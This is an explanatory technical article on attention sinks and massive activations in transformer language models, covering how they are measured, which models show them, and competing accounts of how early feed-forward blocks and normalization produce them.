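# Attention sinks and massive activations: what they do to a language model's hidden states in long contexts

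## What are attention sinks and massive activations?

Attention sinks and massive activations are two patterns in transformer language models, the type of neural network behind nearly all current chatbots. An attention sink is a token (a word or piece of a word) that receives a large share of the model's attention regardless of its meaning, and it is usually the first token of the text. A massive activation is a single number, among the thousands a model holds for a token, that is about a thousand or more times larger than the typical one. The two mostly occur at the same tokens.

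Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to run models on text of unlimited length. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and linked them to attention sinks. Both phenomena make it harder to shorten a model's memory or measure what its internal vectors encode.

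### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In LLaMA2-7B, the Meta model that much of the early work examined, the list has 4,096 entries, or coordinates. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in this model, and the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what was there before:

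$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Many papers call this running sum the residual stream. Since layers only add to the hidden state, a large number added by an early layer stays there until a later layer adds its negative. In the update $F_\ell$, an attention block moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token separately.

Before each block, a step called RMSNorm rescales the hidden state to a fixed length:

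$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of the vector. Real models also multiply each coordinate by a learned constant. The normalization rescales only the copy that enters the block and leaves the running sum unchanged. Without the learned constants, no coordinate of the copy can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 in LLaMA2-7B, and one very large coordinate pushes all the others towards zero because all are divided by the same number.

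An attention block consists of several heads that work side by side. In each head, learned matrices turn every token's rescaled hidden state into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of token $t$ with the key of each token $j$ by taking their dot product, and softmax converts the resulting scores into weights:

$$a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_h})}$$

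where $d_h$ is the length of a query or key. The head's output for token $t$ is the sum of the values $v_j$, each multiplied by its weight $a_{t,j}$. The sum in the denominator stops at $t$ because of the causal mask, a rule that hides later tokens from earlier ones.

The weights in this formula sum to one, so a head must distribute all of its attention even when no earlier token is relevant. The first token is the only one that every token in the text can attend to, and it can attend only to itself. The exponential turns modest differences in score into large differences in weight. If a query scores 8 against the first token and 0 against each of 1,000 others, the first token receives 75% of the attention.

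Most recent models mark word order with rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position in the text. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between the two tokens, not on their absolute positions.

A language model generates text one token at a time. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in a KV cache and reads them back at each step. The cache grows with the text. Deleting the oldest entries (eviction) saves memory, but output quality collapses once the entries for the first tokens are deleted, so StreamingLLM, the method of Xiao and colleagues, always keeps a few of them.

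### Attention sinks

Xiao and colleagues plotted the attention scores of Llama-2-7B, averaged over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each. In the first two layers, the most recent tokens score highest. From the third layer on, the first token receives heavy attention in all heads. The token's meaning has little to do with this, since the model still attended heavily to the first four positions when they replaced the tokens there with line breaks.

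*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink token as one that receives a very large amount of attention but carries little information. A token that receives high attention because it is informative is therefore not a sink. Punctuation and start-of-text markers fit the definition, and so does the first word of a text, whatever it is, when judged by its usefulness to the hundredth token.

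The natural quantity to measure is the sink share, the fraction of one head's attention that lands on the sink token. A model has hundreds of heads, however, and looking at them one by one gives no overall figure. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, supplied one. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$ they average the attention that the first token receives from all $T$ tokens of a text:

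$$\alpha^{\ell,h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a^{\ell,h}_{t,1}$$

They then count the heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, out of $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers:

$$\text{sink ratio} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\left[\alpha^{\ell,h} > \varepsilon\right]$$

The standard settings are $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$. In a 64-token text, a head that spread its attention evenly over all visible tokens would give the first token about 0.07 on average, about a quarter of the threshold. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled reason for using exactly 0.3. They chose it because it is strict and because the result depends less on text length than at higher thresholds.

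Their figures for four models, rounded to whole per cents of heads:

| Model | Ordinary text | Chat version, ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 99 | 99 | 91 | 0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92 | 93 | 90 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 88 | 75 | 0 |
| GPT2-XL | 77 | – | 70 | 62 |

Attention sinks persist when the text is gibberish, and training a model for chat barely changes them, except in Mistral-7B, where the sink ratio drops by nine points. In models with rotary encoding, however, the sink disappears when the text repeats a single token. Gu and colleagues prove that every position then has exactly the same hidden state, so every token carries massive activations, and the attention that would have gone to the first token spreads over all of them. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each position at its input, so the repeated tokens remain distinguishable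 and the sink persists. Gu and colleagues also found sinks in a model as small as Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters.

The sink ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, so a ratio of 99% on a text of only 64 tokens doesn't measure what happens at position 50,000. Papers also compute the ratio differently, so their results are only roughly comparable. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) count a head if any token in the first half of the text passes the threshold, which catches sinks that the first-token version misses.

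### Massive activations

The criterion for a massive activation comes from Sun and colleagues. A value qualifies if its size exceeds 100 and is at least, or around, 1,000 times the median size of all values at that layer, taken over every token in the text. They call this definition loose, and it does leave borderline cases, but in most models the gap between the few huge values and the rest is so wide that the exact cut hardly matters:

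| Model | Five largest values | Top 1% begins at | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477.3; 156.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 50.5; 47.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,014.5; 467.8; 302.8 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

The table gives sizes without signs. In LLaMA2-7B the largest value is positive and the second largest negative. In LLaMA2-70B some values pass 15,000.

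Massive activations are very few and appear in fixed places. A short sentence in LLaMA2-7B produces about 40,000 values at one layer, and at most four of them are massive. All four lie in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token of the text and at the first period or newline. If the text has no period or newline, only the two at the first token remain. The same pattern appears in longer inputs. Sun and colleagues ran their models on 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each, and the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. For a value of median size, the standard deviation was larger than the average.

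In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear suddenly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and then shrink. In LLaMA2-13B, they appear just as suddenly at layer 4. Because they appear within a single layer in both models, slow accumulation over many layers can't be the cause there.

The coordinates are fixed in every model that Sun and colleagues examined, but the tokens differ, and they sort the models into three classes:

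- Massive activations at the first token only: LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2.
- At the first token and the first period or newline: LLaMA2-7B and its chat version.
- At the first token, at delimiters such as periods, commas and newlines, and at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and", "from" or "of": LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2.

Even in Mixtral-8x7B, which belongs to the last class, the tokens with massive activations are mostly in the early part of a 4,096-token text. Chat training leaves the sizes and positions of massive activations largely unchanged, though it removed those at newlines in Mixtral-8x7B. Adding a special start-of-text marker at the beginning moves some massive activations onto it in Mixtral-8x7B, but doesn't change their positions in the two smaller LLaMA2 models.

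Once massive activations appear in LLaMA2-7B, most attention goes to the tokens that have them, which are the first token and the period or newline. Sun and colleagues observed that attention scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, while scores against these special tokens are slightly positive, so softmax gives the special tokens most of the weight. A sink at a period early in the text is therefore normal in some models, and counting sinks only at the first token will miss it.

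### Outlier dimensions are something else

Researchers who compressed models had found large values in hidden states before 2024. In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues described them as outlier features, which are coordinates whose values are large at many tokens. Such coordinates are usually called outlier dimensions. Massive activations are different, but the two are easy to confuse, and the literature does not always distinguish them. For instance, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* credits the 2022 work with first identifying massive activations.

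The hidden states of a text at one layer form a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. An outlier dimension is a column with large entries in nearly every row, whereas a massive activation is a single very large entry in a column whose other entries are mostly unremarkable.

Sun and colleagues checked whether outlier dimensions are the same coordinates that hold massive activations. They used the 2022 definition, which counts a coordinate as an outlier if its values exceed 6.0 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. LLaMA2-7B had 10 outlier dimensions and LLaMA2-13B had 25, and none of them held massive activations.

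The result depends partly on the definition. Two huge values in a column of 4,096 tokens make up 0.05% of the tokens, far below the required 6%, so massive activations alone could never put a column on the list. The test therefore shows that columns 1415 and 2533 are not also large at many other tokens, as they easily could have been. It covers two models of one family, and its 6% threshold is lower than "most tokens", the usual description of an outlier dimension. Sun and colleagues also found the reverse case in an image model, the large version of MAE, where a coordinate had uniformly large values at every token and no massive activations.

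Dropping the first token, or the two or three affected tokens, from a set of hidden states removes the massive activations but not the outlier dimensions. Any measurement that large values distort therefore needs a different correction for each.

### Where they occur today

Attention sinks and massive activations remain common in open-weight models released since LLaMA2, which dates from 2023. The evidence is limited to open-weight models because outsiders cannot read the hidden states of closed ones.

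The most thorough check on standard transformers is in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, which tests every token in the vocabularies of Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters by placing each one in the first position. Massive activations developed there for 99.77% of tokens in Llama 3 8B, 99.93% in Qwen3 8B and 98.40% in Qwen2.5 7B. The exceptions were mainly characters from rare scripts that seldom appeared in the training data. The token's position therefore matters far more than which token it is. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, report that sinks and an extreme first-token hidden state appear together in models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, including Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B.

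Massive activations vary widely in size. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) examines LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reports a peak of about 400 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. That peak still meets the 2024 criterion for a massive activation, but it is far below the thousands found in the older, larger models.

Some newer models have many attention sinks besides the first token. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) counts sink tokens in 30 long chains of reasoning about competition mathematics. In the Qwen3 models, each text has one primary sink, which appears at layer 2 or layer 6 depending on model size. In models with at least 4 billion parameters, secondary sinks also appear at other tokens in later layers. Across the 30 texts, Qwen3-4B has about a hundred secondary sinks, while Qwen3-32B has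 33,727, more than a thousand per text.

Changes in architecture have affected attention sinks more than increases in model size have. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, alternates full-attention layers with layers that attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Once the first token falls outside that window, its attention weight in the limited layers is zero by construction. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) still find a sink in the model's full-attention layers, and they also find sinks in Qwen2.5, Qwen3, GLM-4 and GLM-Z1.

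Hybrid models replace most attention layers with linear attention or a similar mechanism, which compresses all earlier text into a fixed-size memory. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined 12 published hybrids from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families, the largest with 397 billion parameters. All 12 have massive activations, but the values peak just before each full-attention layer and fall by varying amounts in between, rather than staying on a long plateau as in LLaMA2. In small hybrids that the researchers trained themselves, massive activations were much smaller, but still present, when the full-attention layers had output gates (learned factors that let a head output almost nothing). Qwen3.5 has such gates and still shows the pattern of peaks.

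In a hybrid model, sinks can appear, disappear and reappear from one full-attention layer to the next. Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers, of which 16 use full attention. Yang and Song count a layer as having a sink when at least half of its heads give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention, averaged over queries from the seventeenth token on. A sink appeared somewhere in the model for 45 of 50 prompts with texts of 64 tokens, but for only 27 with texts of 256 tokens. The sink persisted to the next full-attention layer in only 5 of those 27. Of the 50 prompts, 11 showed a sink at layer 15, none at layer 19, 11 at layer 47 and none at layer 51.

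Attention sinks and massive activations also occur in models that don't generate text. According to the survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues, the sinks in BERT, an older model that reads a sentence in both directions, are its separator and classification markers, and the sinks in image models are patches of empty background. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in the large versions of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. These activations appear in fixed coordinates, as in language models, but the affected patches change from one image to the next. Image models have no causal mask, so the first token is not the only one visible to all the others.

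## How does a model produce a massive activation, and how does that create a sink?

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, gives the most complete account, tracing the huge values through Llama and Qwen models. An early feed-forward block writes a few huge numbers into the first token's hidden state, and the residual sum carries them through the middle layers. Normalization then turns that hidden state into nearly the same vector for every text, and many heads learn queries that match it. Later papers confirm parts of this account but disagree about how the feed-forward block produces the values and whether the values always come before the sink.

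### Rise, plateau and fall

Sun, Canziani and colleagues count attention blocks and feed-forward blocks separately, so a model with 32 layers has 64 blocks. Odd-numbered blocks are attention and even-numbered blocks are feed-forward. After each block, they record the three largest values in the hidden state and in the block's own output. The largest hidden-state values jump at one or two early "step-up" blocks, stay level for most of the network and return to normal at a few late "step-down" blocks.

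| Model | Blocks in total | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |

Block 4 is the feed-forward half of layer 2, where massive activations first appeared in the 2024 study of LLaMA2-7B. All the step-up blocks in the table are feed-forward blocks.

The plateau persists because the middle blocks add little to the affected coordinates. Their contributions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations, so a value of 2,500 changes by roughly 2.5 to 25 per block. The step-down blocks then add values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which cancel the massive activations. Without this cancellation, the final normalization would shrink the rest of the vector just before the model predicts the next token.

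Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, noticed that huge values reappear at the first token in the last two layers, but did not explain them. These values may be the outputs of the step-down blocks, which cancel the massive activation. A step-down block's output is as large as the massive activation it removes, and in Qwen3-8B the two step-down blocks are in the last two layers, 35 and 36.

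Hybrid models have separate peaks instead of a plateau, but the peaks merge into a plateau as full-attention layers become more frequent. Su, Sun and colleagues observed this in small hybrids they trained with one full-attention layer for every 24, 12, 6 or 3 linear ones. In the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", only "Summer" and the first period, the tokens that act as sinks, developed large values. Since the peaks come just before the full-attention layers, the large values probably serve the softmax attention that comes next.

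### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

In Llama-style models, the feed-forward block takes the normalized hidden state $x$ and computes

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each turn $x$ into a longer list of intermediate values, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the result back to $d$ coordinates. The function $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative. This design is called SwiGLU.

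The block multiplies two quantities that each depend on $x$, so its output can grow with the square of the input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran LLaMA2-7B on 1,024 sentences and found that SiLU barely changes the direction or length of the gate values at tokens that are about to develop massive activations. For those tokens $\text{SiLU}(z)$ can be replaced by $z$. Write $g_i$ and $u_i$ for the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $D_{ki}$ for the entries of $W_{\text{down}}$. Coordinate $k$ of the output is then

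$$y_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x) = x^\top U_k\, x, \qquad U_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top$$

Only the symmetric part of $U_k$, which is $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k + U_k^\top)$, affects the result. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_j$ of length one with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, so

$$y_k \approx \sum_j \lambda_j\,(s_j\cdot x)^2$$

For the coordinates that hold massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, one eigenvalue $\lambda_\star$ is orders of magnitude larger than the others, and only its term matters. RMSNorm has given $x$ the length $\sqrt d$, and $s_\star$ has length one, so $s_\star\cdot x = \sqrt d\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Therefore

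$$y_k \approx \lambda_\star\,(s_\star\cdot x)^2 = \lambda_\star\, d\cos^2\theta$$

(The preprint prints the last expression as $\lambda_\star\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which drops the square. The learned constants of RMSNorm cause no trouble here, because they can be folded into the weight matrices.)

If a vector points in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output is about $\lambda_\star$. The output is $d\lambda_\star$ if the vector points exactly along $s_\star$, which is 4,096 times as large in LLaMA2-7B. A block can therefore give one token an enormous value while barely changing the others.

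The formula also explains why massive activations are so regular. The affected coordinates share nearly the same direction $s_\star$, so an input aligned with it makes them all large together. The squared term is never negative, so each value has the sign of its eigenvalue. The ratio between two values is the ratio of their eigenvalues. In LLaMA2-7B, coordinate 1415 is the large positive one and coordinate 2533 the large negative one, whatever the text.

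The weights have the structure the formula requires. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the overall size of $U_k$ for every coordinate and feed-forward block in LLaMA2-7B, and found it exceptionally large only for the coordinates with massive activations, and only in the step-up and step-down blocks. Each large $U_k$ comes from a few intermediate units with unusually large entries in $W_{\text{down}}$, and for those units the rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ point in almost the same direction. If $u_i$ is a multiple of $g_i$, the product $(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x)$ is a multiple of $(g_i\cdot x)^2$, so a single unit is enough to create the dominant eigenvector. This would also explain why the coordinates share $s_\star$, since one unit writes to several coordinates at once.

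Feed-forward blocks that don't use SwiGLU can also produce these spikes. GPT-2 has massive activations, and its feed-forward blocks have no gate. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports similar spikes in a very small GPT with an ordinary, ungated feed-forward block, and locates their start in the up-projection. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found spikes in models they retrained with other kinds of feed-forward block, so their work conflicts with this result less than *Bug or Feature²* suggests when it presents the result as evidence against them.

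### Why the first token sets it off

The amplifier needs an input that lines up with $s_\star$. The first token supplies one because of the causal mask. Its softmax has a single term, so $a_{1,1} = 1$ in every head, and the queries and keys have no influence on the result. The attention block reduces to one fixed matrix:

$$\text{Attn}(x_1) = \sum_{h} W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)} x_1 = W_{VO}\,x_1$$

Here $W_V^{(h)}$ produces the value vector in head $h$, and $W_O^{(h)}$ maps it back to the hidden state. The matrix $W_{VO}$ is the same for every text, and in the early layers it moves first tokens towards $s_\star$. A later token receives a mix of many value vectors, and the mix changes with the text, so no fixed matrix can move the token towards $s_\star$ in the same way.

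The first token's hidden state therefore depends only on which token it is. If every text begins with the same start marker, the first hidden state at each layer is the same for every text.

This explains why almost any token develops massive activations when placed first but rarely does so at later positions. In all seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary develops them in the first position. In LLaMA2-7B, only 113 of 32,000 tokens do not. The exceptions have input vectors that are still close to their random starting values, presumably because training seldom updated them. The fixed matrix evidently depends on something that well-trained input vectors share.

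Periods and newlines develop massive activations differently from first tokens. Their input vectors are nearly parallel to the learned constants of RMSNorm, so they come out of the early normalization steps unusually large. Many heads then make the token attend mostly to itself, whatever came before it. This puts the token in almost the same situation as a first token, and the same matrices push it towards $s_\star$. In LLaMA2-7B, however, only the first period or newline has massive activations. Since this explanation would seem to apply to every period in a text, something else must prevent the later ones from developing them.

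### The causal mask or the position encoding?

A first token differs from the others in its attention to itself and its position in the rotary encoding, and it is often a special start marker. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) separated these influences in five models, using 100 Wikipedia texts of 64 tokens each.

They tested the position encoding by removing the start marker and rotating the first token's key as if the token were at a random later position. They tested the attention pattern by forcing the sixteenth token to attend only to itself, as a first token must. The table gives the sink ratio, as a percentage of heads, at the first or the sixteenth token.

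| Model | Token 1, unchanged | Token 1, key moved | Token 16, unchanged | Token 16, attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 93 | 93 | 1 | 84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92 | 91 | 0 | 74 |
| Qwen2-7B | 82 | 79 | 0 | 51 |
| Pythia-1B | 73 | 75 | 0 | 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 15 | 4 | 15 |

Restricting the attention creates a sink and massive activations in the middle of a text, whereas moving the key has little effect. Forcing the restricted pattern in layers 1 to 3 alone produces 90 to 93% of the full effect, while forcing it in three middle or late layers produces essentially none. In LLaMA2-7B, forcing it in layer 1 alone is not enough. This fits a step-up block in layer 2, because that layer's attention block can still mix in other tokens.

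Kiya and colleagues then tested whether massive activations depend on a token attending to itself, or only on the unmixed output that results. When a text repeats one token, all its value vectors are identical, so a weighted average of them returns that same vector whatever the attention weights. Massive activations then appear at every position, as Gu and colleagues had also found. When Kiya and colleagues inserted a different token in second or third place, massive activations remained at the tokens before it and subsided after it. Massive activations therefore depend on the output containing a single value vector, rather than on self-attention by the token. The pattern was clear in LLaMA2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2-7B, weaker in Mistral-7B and barely present in Pythia-1B, where the sink ratio at the first token stayed below 1%.

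This is good causal support for the first-token account, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues only observed what the fixed matrix does. The evidence against position encoding supports a narrower claim than the paper's title, because the experiment changed the first token's key but none of the queries, and all five models use rotary encoding. The experiment also did not test whether periods become sinks in the same way, though a period that attends mostly to itself would also have a nearly unmixed output.

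Token identity still affects where a sink forms. When Kiya and colleagues moved the start marker to position 16 in LLaMA2-7B, 76% of heads had a sink at the marker, while 92% still had one at the first position. In Mistral-7B, 64% had a sink at the moved marker and only 17% had one at the first position, so that model depends mostly on the marker. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) describes a similar test with an end-of-sequence marker. A first-position sink forms without any marker in the text, but an inserted marker becomes the strongest sink in 88 to 95% of evaluations of a standard model. A familiar marker can apparently replace the first position as the strongest sink, even in the middle of a text.

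### What normalization does to the huge values

By the time the first token enters the next attention block, RMSNorm has removed the huge values but kept their proportions. Take LLaMA2-7B. In the 100 long texts that Sun, Chen and colleagues used in 2024, the two largest values averaged 2,557 and −1,507. Suppose that the first token has these two values and that each of its other 4,094 coordinates has the median size of 0.2. The length of the hidden state is

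$$\lVert h\rVert = \sqrt{2557^2 + 1507^2 + 4094\times 0.2^2} \approx 2968$$

RMSNorm multiplies every coordinate by $64/2968 \approx 0.0216$:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1415 | 2,557 | 55.1 |
| Coordinate 2533 | −1,507 | −32.5 |
| An ordinary coordinate | 0.2 | 0.004 |

The 4,094 ordinary coordinates contribute about 164 to the hidden state's squared length of 8.8 million, so after normalization the attention block receives almost none of the information they encode about the token. In an ordinary token whose coordinates have a root mean square of 0.4, the normalization factor would be 2.5. A coordinate of 0.2 would then become 0.5, more than a hundred times its normalized value in the token with the massive activation.

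The result is also nearly the same for every token with massive activations. In the short LLaMA2-7B example, the four massive values are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477.3, and they occur in the same two coordinates at two tokens. If the two larger values belong to one token and the two smaller values to the other, their sizes after normalization are about 55.1 and 32.5 for the larger pair and 55.0 and 32.7 for the smaller pair. The attention block therefore receives practically identical inputs from the two tokens, even though the original values differ by a factor of more than three.

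Measurements support this. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the hidden states of such tokens in LLaMA2-7B point in varied directions before the step-up block and in almost the same direction after it, with cosine similarities close to 1. Shi and colleagues found the same similarity across different inputs in Qwen3-4B. That model doesn't add a start marker, so a fixed first token can't be the reason.

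### From a constant vector to a sink

Since the normalized hidden state has only two coordinates of any size, the key that a head computes from it is a sum of two fixed vectors:

$$k_{\text{sink}} \approx 55.1\,w_{1415} - 32.5\,w_{2533}$$

Here $w_j$ is the part of the key matrix that multiplies coordinate $j$, including RMSNorm's learned constant. Each head has its own $w_{1415}$ and $w_{2533}$, but within a head the key is the same for every text. This remains true at the first token after rotary encoding, because that token's position never changes. Keys have 128 dimensions in LLaMA2-7B, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of tokens with massive activations typically occupy only one or two of them.

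A model can easily learn queries for a key that never changes, because training only has to shape the query matrix so that most ordinary queries have a larger dot product with that key than with ordinary keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues find that in heads with sinks, ordinary queries lie closer to the constant key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. In heads without a sink, the queries are about equally far from both, and attention depends on content.

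Their evidence for the distances is a t-SNE plot of one head of each kind. Such plots draw high-dimensional points on a plane and preserve neighbourhoods better than distances, so the plot illustrates the gap more than it measures it. The attention scores from 2024 are more direct evidence that the gap exists, because they are slightly positive for the special tokens and mostly negative between ordinary ones.

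The gap between the sink token's score and the other tokens' scores has to grow with the length of the text. If $n$ ordinary tokens all have the same score, the sink token keeps half of the attention only when its score is $\ln n$ higher. That is 4.2 for 64 tokens, 8.3 for 4,096 and 11.5 for 100,000. Because this increase is slow, one constant key can hold a large share of attention over very different lengths.

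If massive activations cause the sink, they should also come first. In LLaMA2-7B they do: the values appear in the output of layer 2, and attention concentrates from layer 3 on. Other models are less tidy:

- In Qwen3, Yang and Song found massive activations arising at layer 6 for all 50 of their prompts. The sink formed at layer 7 for 40 of them, as expected, but already at layer 3 for the other 10.
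- In Mistral-7B, Kiya and colleagues saw the sink at a relocated start marker form before the massive activations did.
- In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues found a sink in the attention block of layer 7. The massive activations come from the feed-forward block of that same layer, which runs after the attention block.

Shi and colleagues suggest that the first token's hidden state has already settled into its direction by then, and that the feed-forward block only makes it longer. This is plausible because RMSNorm discards the length of a hidden state. If the first token's direction is distinctive enough, its key could be stable without a massive activation. The massive activation would then strengthen an existing sink by making the key more constant.

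Yang and Song also found an earlier sign of the sink by using singular values to measure how the hidden states of all tokens spread over different directions. This spread helps predict a sink, most clearly two or three layers ahead, and a single extreme value does not account for it. Altering the spread directly weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 and strengthened them in GPT-OSS, but the effects were small. In Qwen2.5, pushing the spread one way instead of the other changed the next layer's attention to the first token by about 0.02.

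### Two later accounts: one layer and one channel

Shi and colleagues trace massive activations to a single "massive emergence layer" in each model. In Qwen3-4B, this is layer 7 for inputs from about ten tokens to more than a thousand. They emphasize the RMSNorm step before the feed-forward block more than Sun, Canziani and colleagues did two months earlier. That step's learned constants are large in exactly the coordinates where the first token has large values, so the first token leaves the normalization much larger than the others. The feed-forward block then amplifies it further.

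They tested the two components by removing each in turn. Without the RMSNorm step, massive activations still formed but were much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, they still appeared in the middle layers and then faded. The second result doesn't quite fit the paper's title. If one feed-forward block were the only source, removing it should leave no massive activations, so other blocks must be able to produce them too.

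In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues trace the trigger to one coordinate of the input to the feed-forward block, which is coordinate 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In their example text, this coordinate is 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the other tokens. All other coordinates at the first token are below 2 in magnitude. They also fed the block random vectors. Moving the largest random value into coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into coordinate 0 or 1742 did not.

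They object mainly to the step in the earlier derivation that replaces $\text{SiLU}(z)$ with $z$. They compared the gate values before and after SiLU at the first token in six models. If the replacement were exact, the cosine similarity and length ratio would both be 1.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
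| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

By their reckoning only LLaMA2-7B comes close enough, and that is the model for which Sun, Canziani and colleagues had demonstrated the step.

Mao and colleagues replace it with a limit. Let coordinate $i$ of the input have the value $c$, and hold the other coordinates fixed. As $c$ grows, SiLU passes the units whose gate weight for that coordinate is positive and shuts off those whose weight is negative. The output approaches

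$$F(x) \approx c^2\sum_{j:\,G_{ji}>0} G_{ji}\,V_{ji}\,D_{\cdot j}$$

where $G$ and $V$ are the entries of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $D_{\cdot j}$ is the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$. In LLaMA-3.2-1B a single column, number 1417, supplies 99.98% of the squared weight in this sum when $i$ is 894. Most of that column's own size lies in a few coordinates, and those are where the massive activations appear. In the other five models, two or three columns of similar shape share the job, and in some of them the trigger is a large negative value.

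This is still a quadratic amplifier, because $\lambda_\star(s_\star\cdot x)^2$ reduces to $\lambda_\star c^2$ when $s_\star$ points along a single coordinate axis. The objection to the SiLU step is also weaker than it looks from the table. The comparison covers all of the thousands of gate values, but massive activations depend on a handful of units. If those few have large positive gate values, SiLU passes them almost unchanged, no matter what it does to the rest. The limit in the newer paper relies on this approximation.

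It is less certain that a single coordinate controls everything. Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token in ten sentences and measured the sink share in the next layer, averaged over heads. The share was 0.89 without the change and fell to about 0.46 once they set the coordinate to −7.5 or lower. The massive activations were gone at −25. This is direct evidence that changing the feed-forward block's input can weaken a sink. Some of the remaining 0.46 is due to the sentences being short, since evenly spread attention would give the first token of a ten-token sentence 0.29 on average.

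But the sink share also stayed near 0.89 for every setting down to −2.5. That range includes the values this coordinate takes in ordinary tokens, which do not become sinks. Giving the first token an ordinary value there therefore does not remove its sink, so its other coordinates must contribute. A direction $s_\star$ with a large weight on one coordinate and smaller weights on others would fit both sets of results better.

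The three papers agree on the larger story. Massive activations start in an early feed-forward block, the residual sum preserves them, and they leave the first token with a nearly constant direction. They don't always agree on the layer. Here are their locations, converted to layers counted from 1:

| Model | Sun, Canziani and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
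| LLaMA2-7B | 2 | – | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 and 5 | 4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B, or QwQ-32B built on it | – | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, or DeepSeek-R1-8B built on it | – | 6 | 2 |

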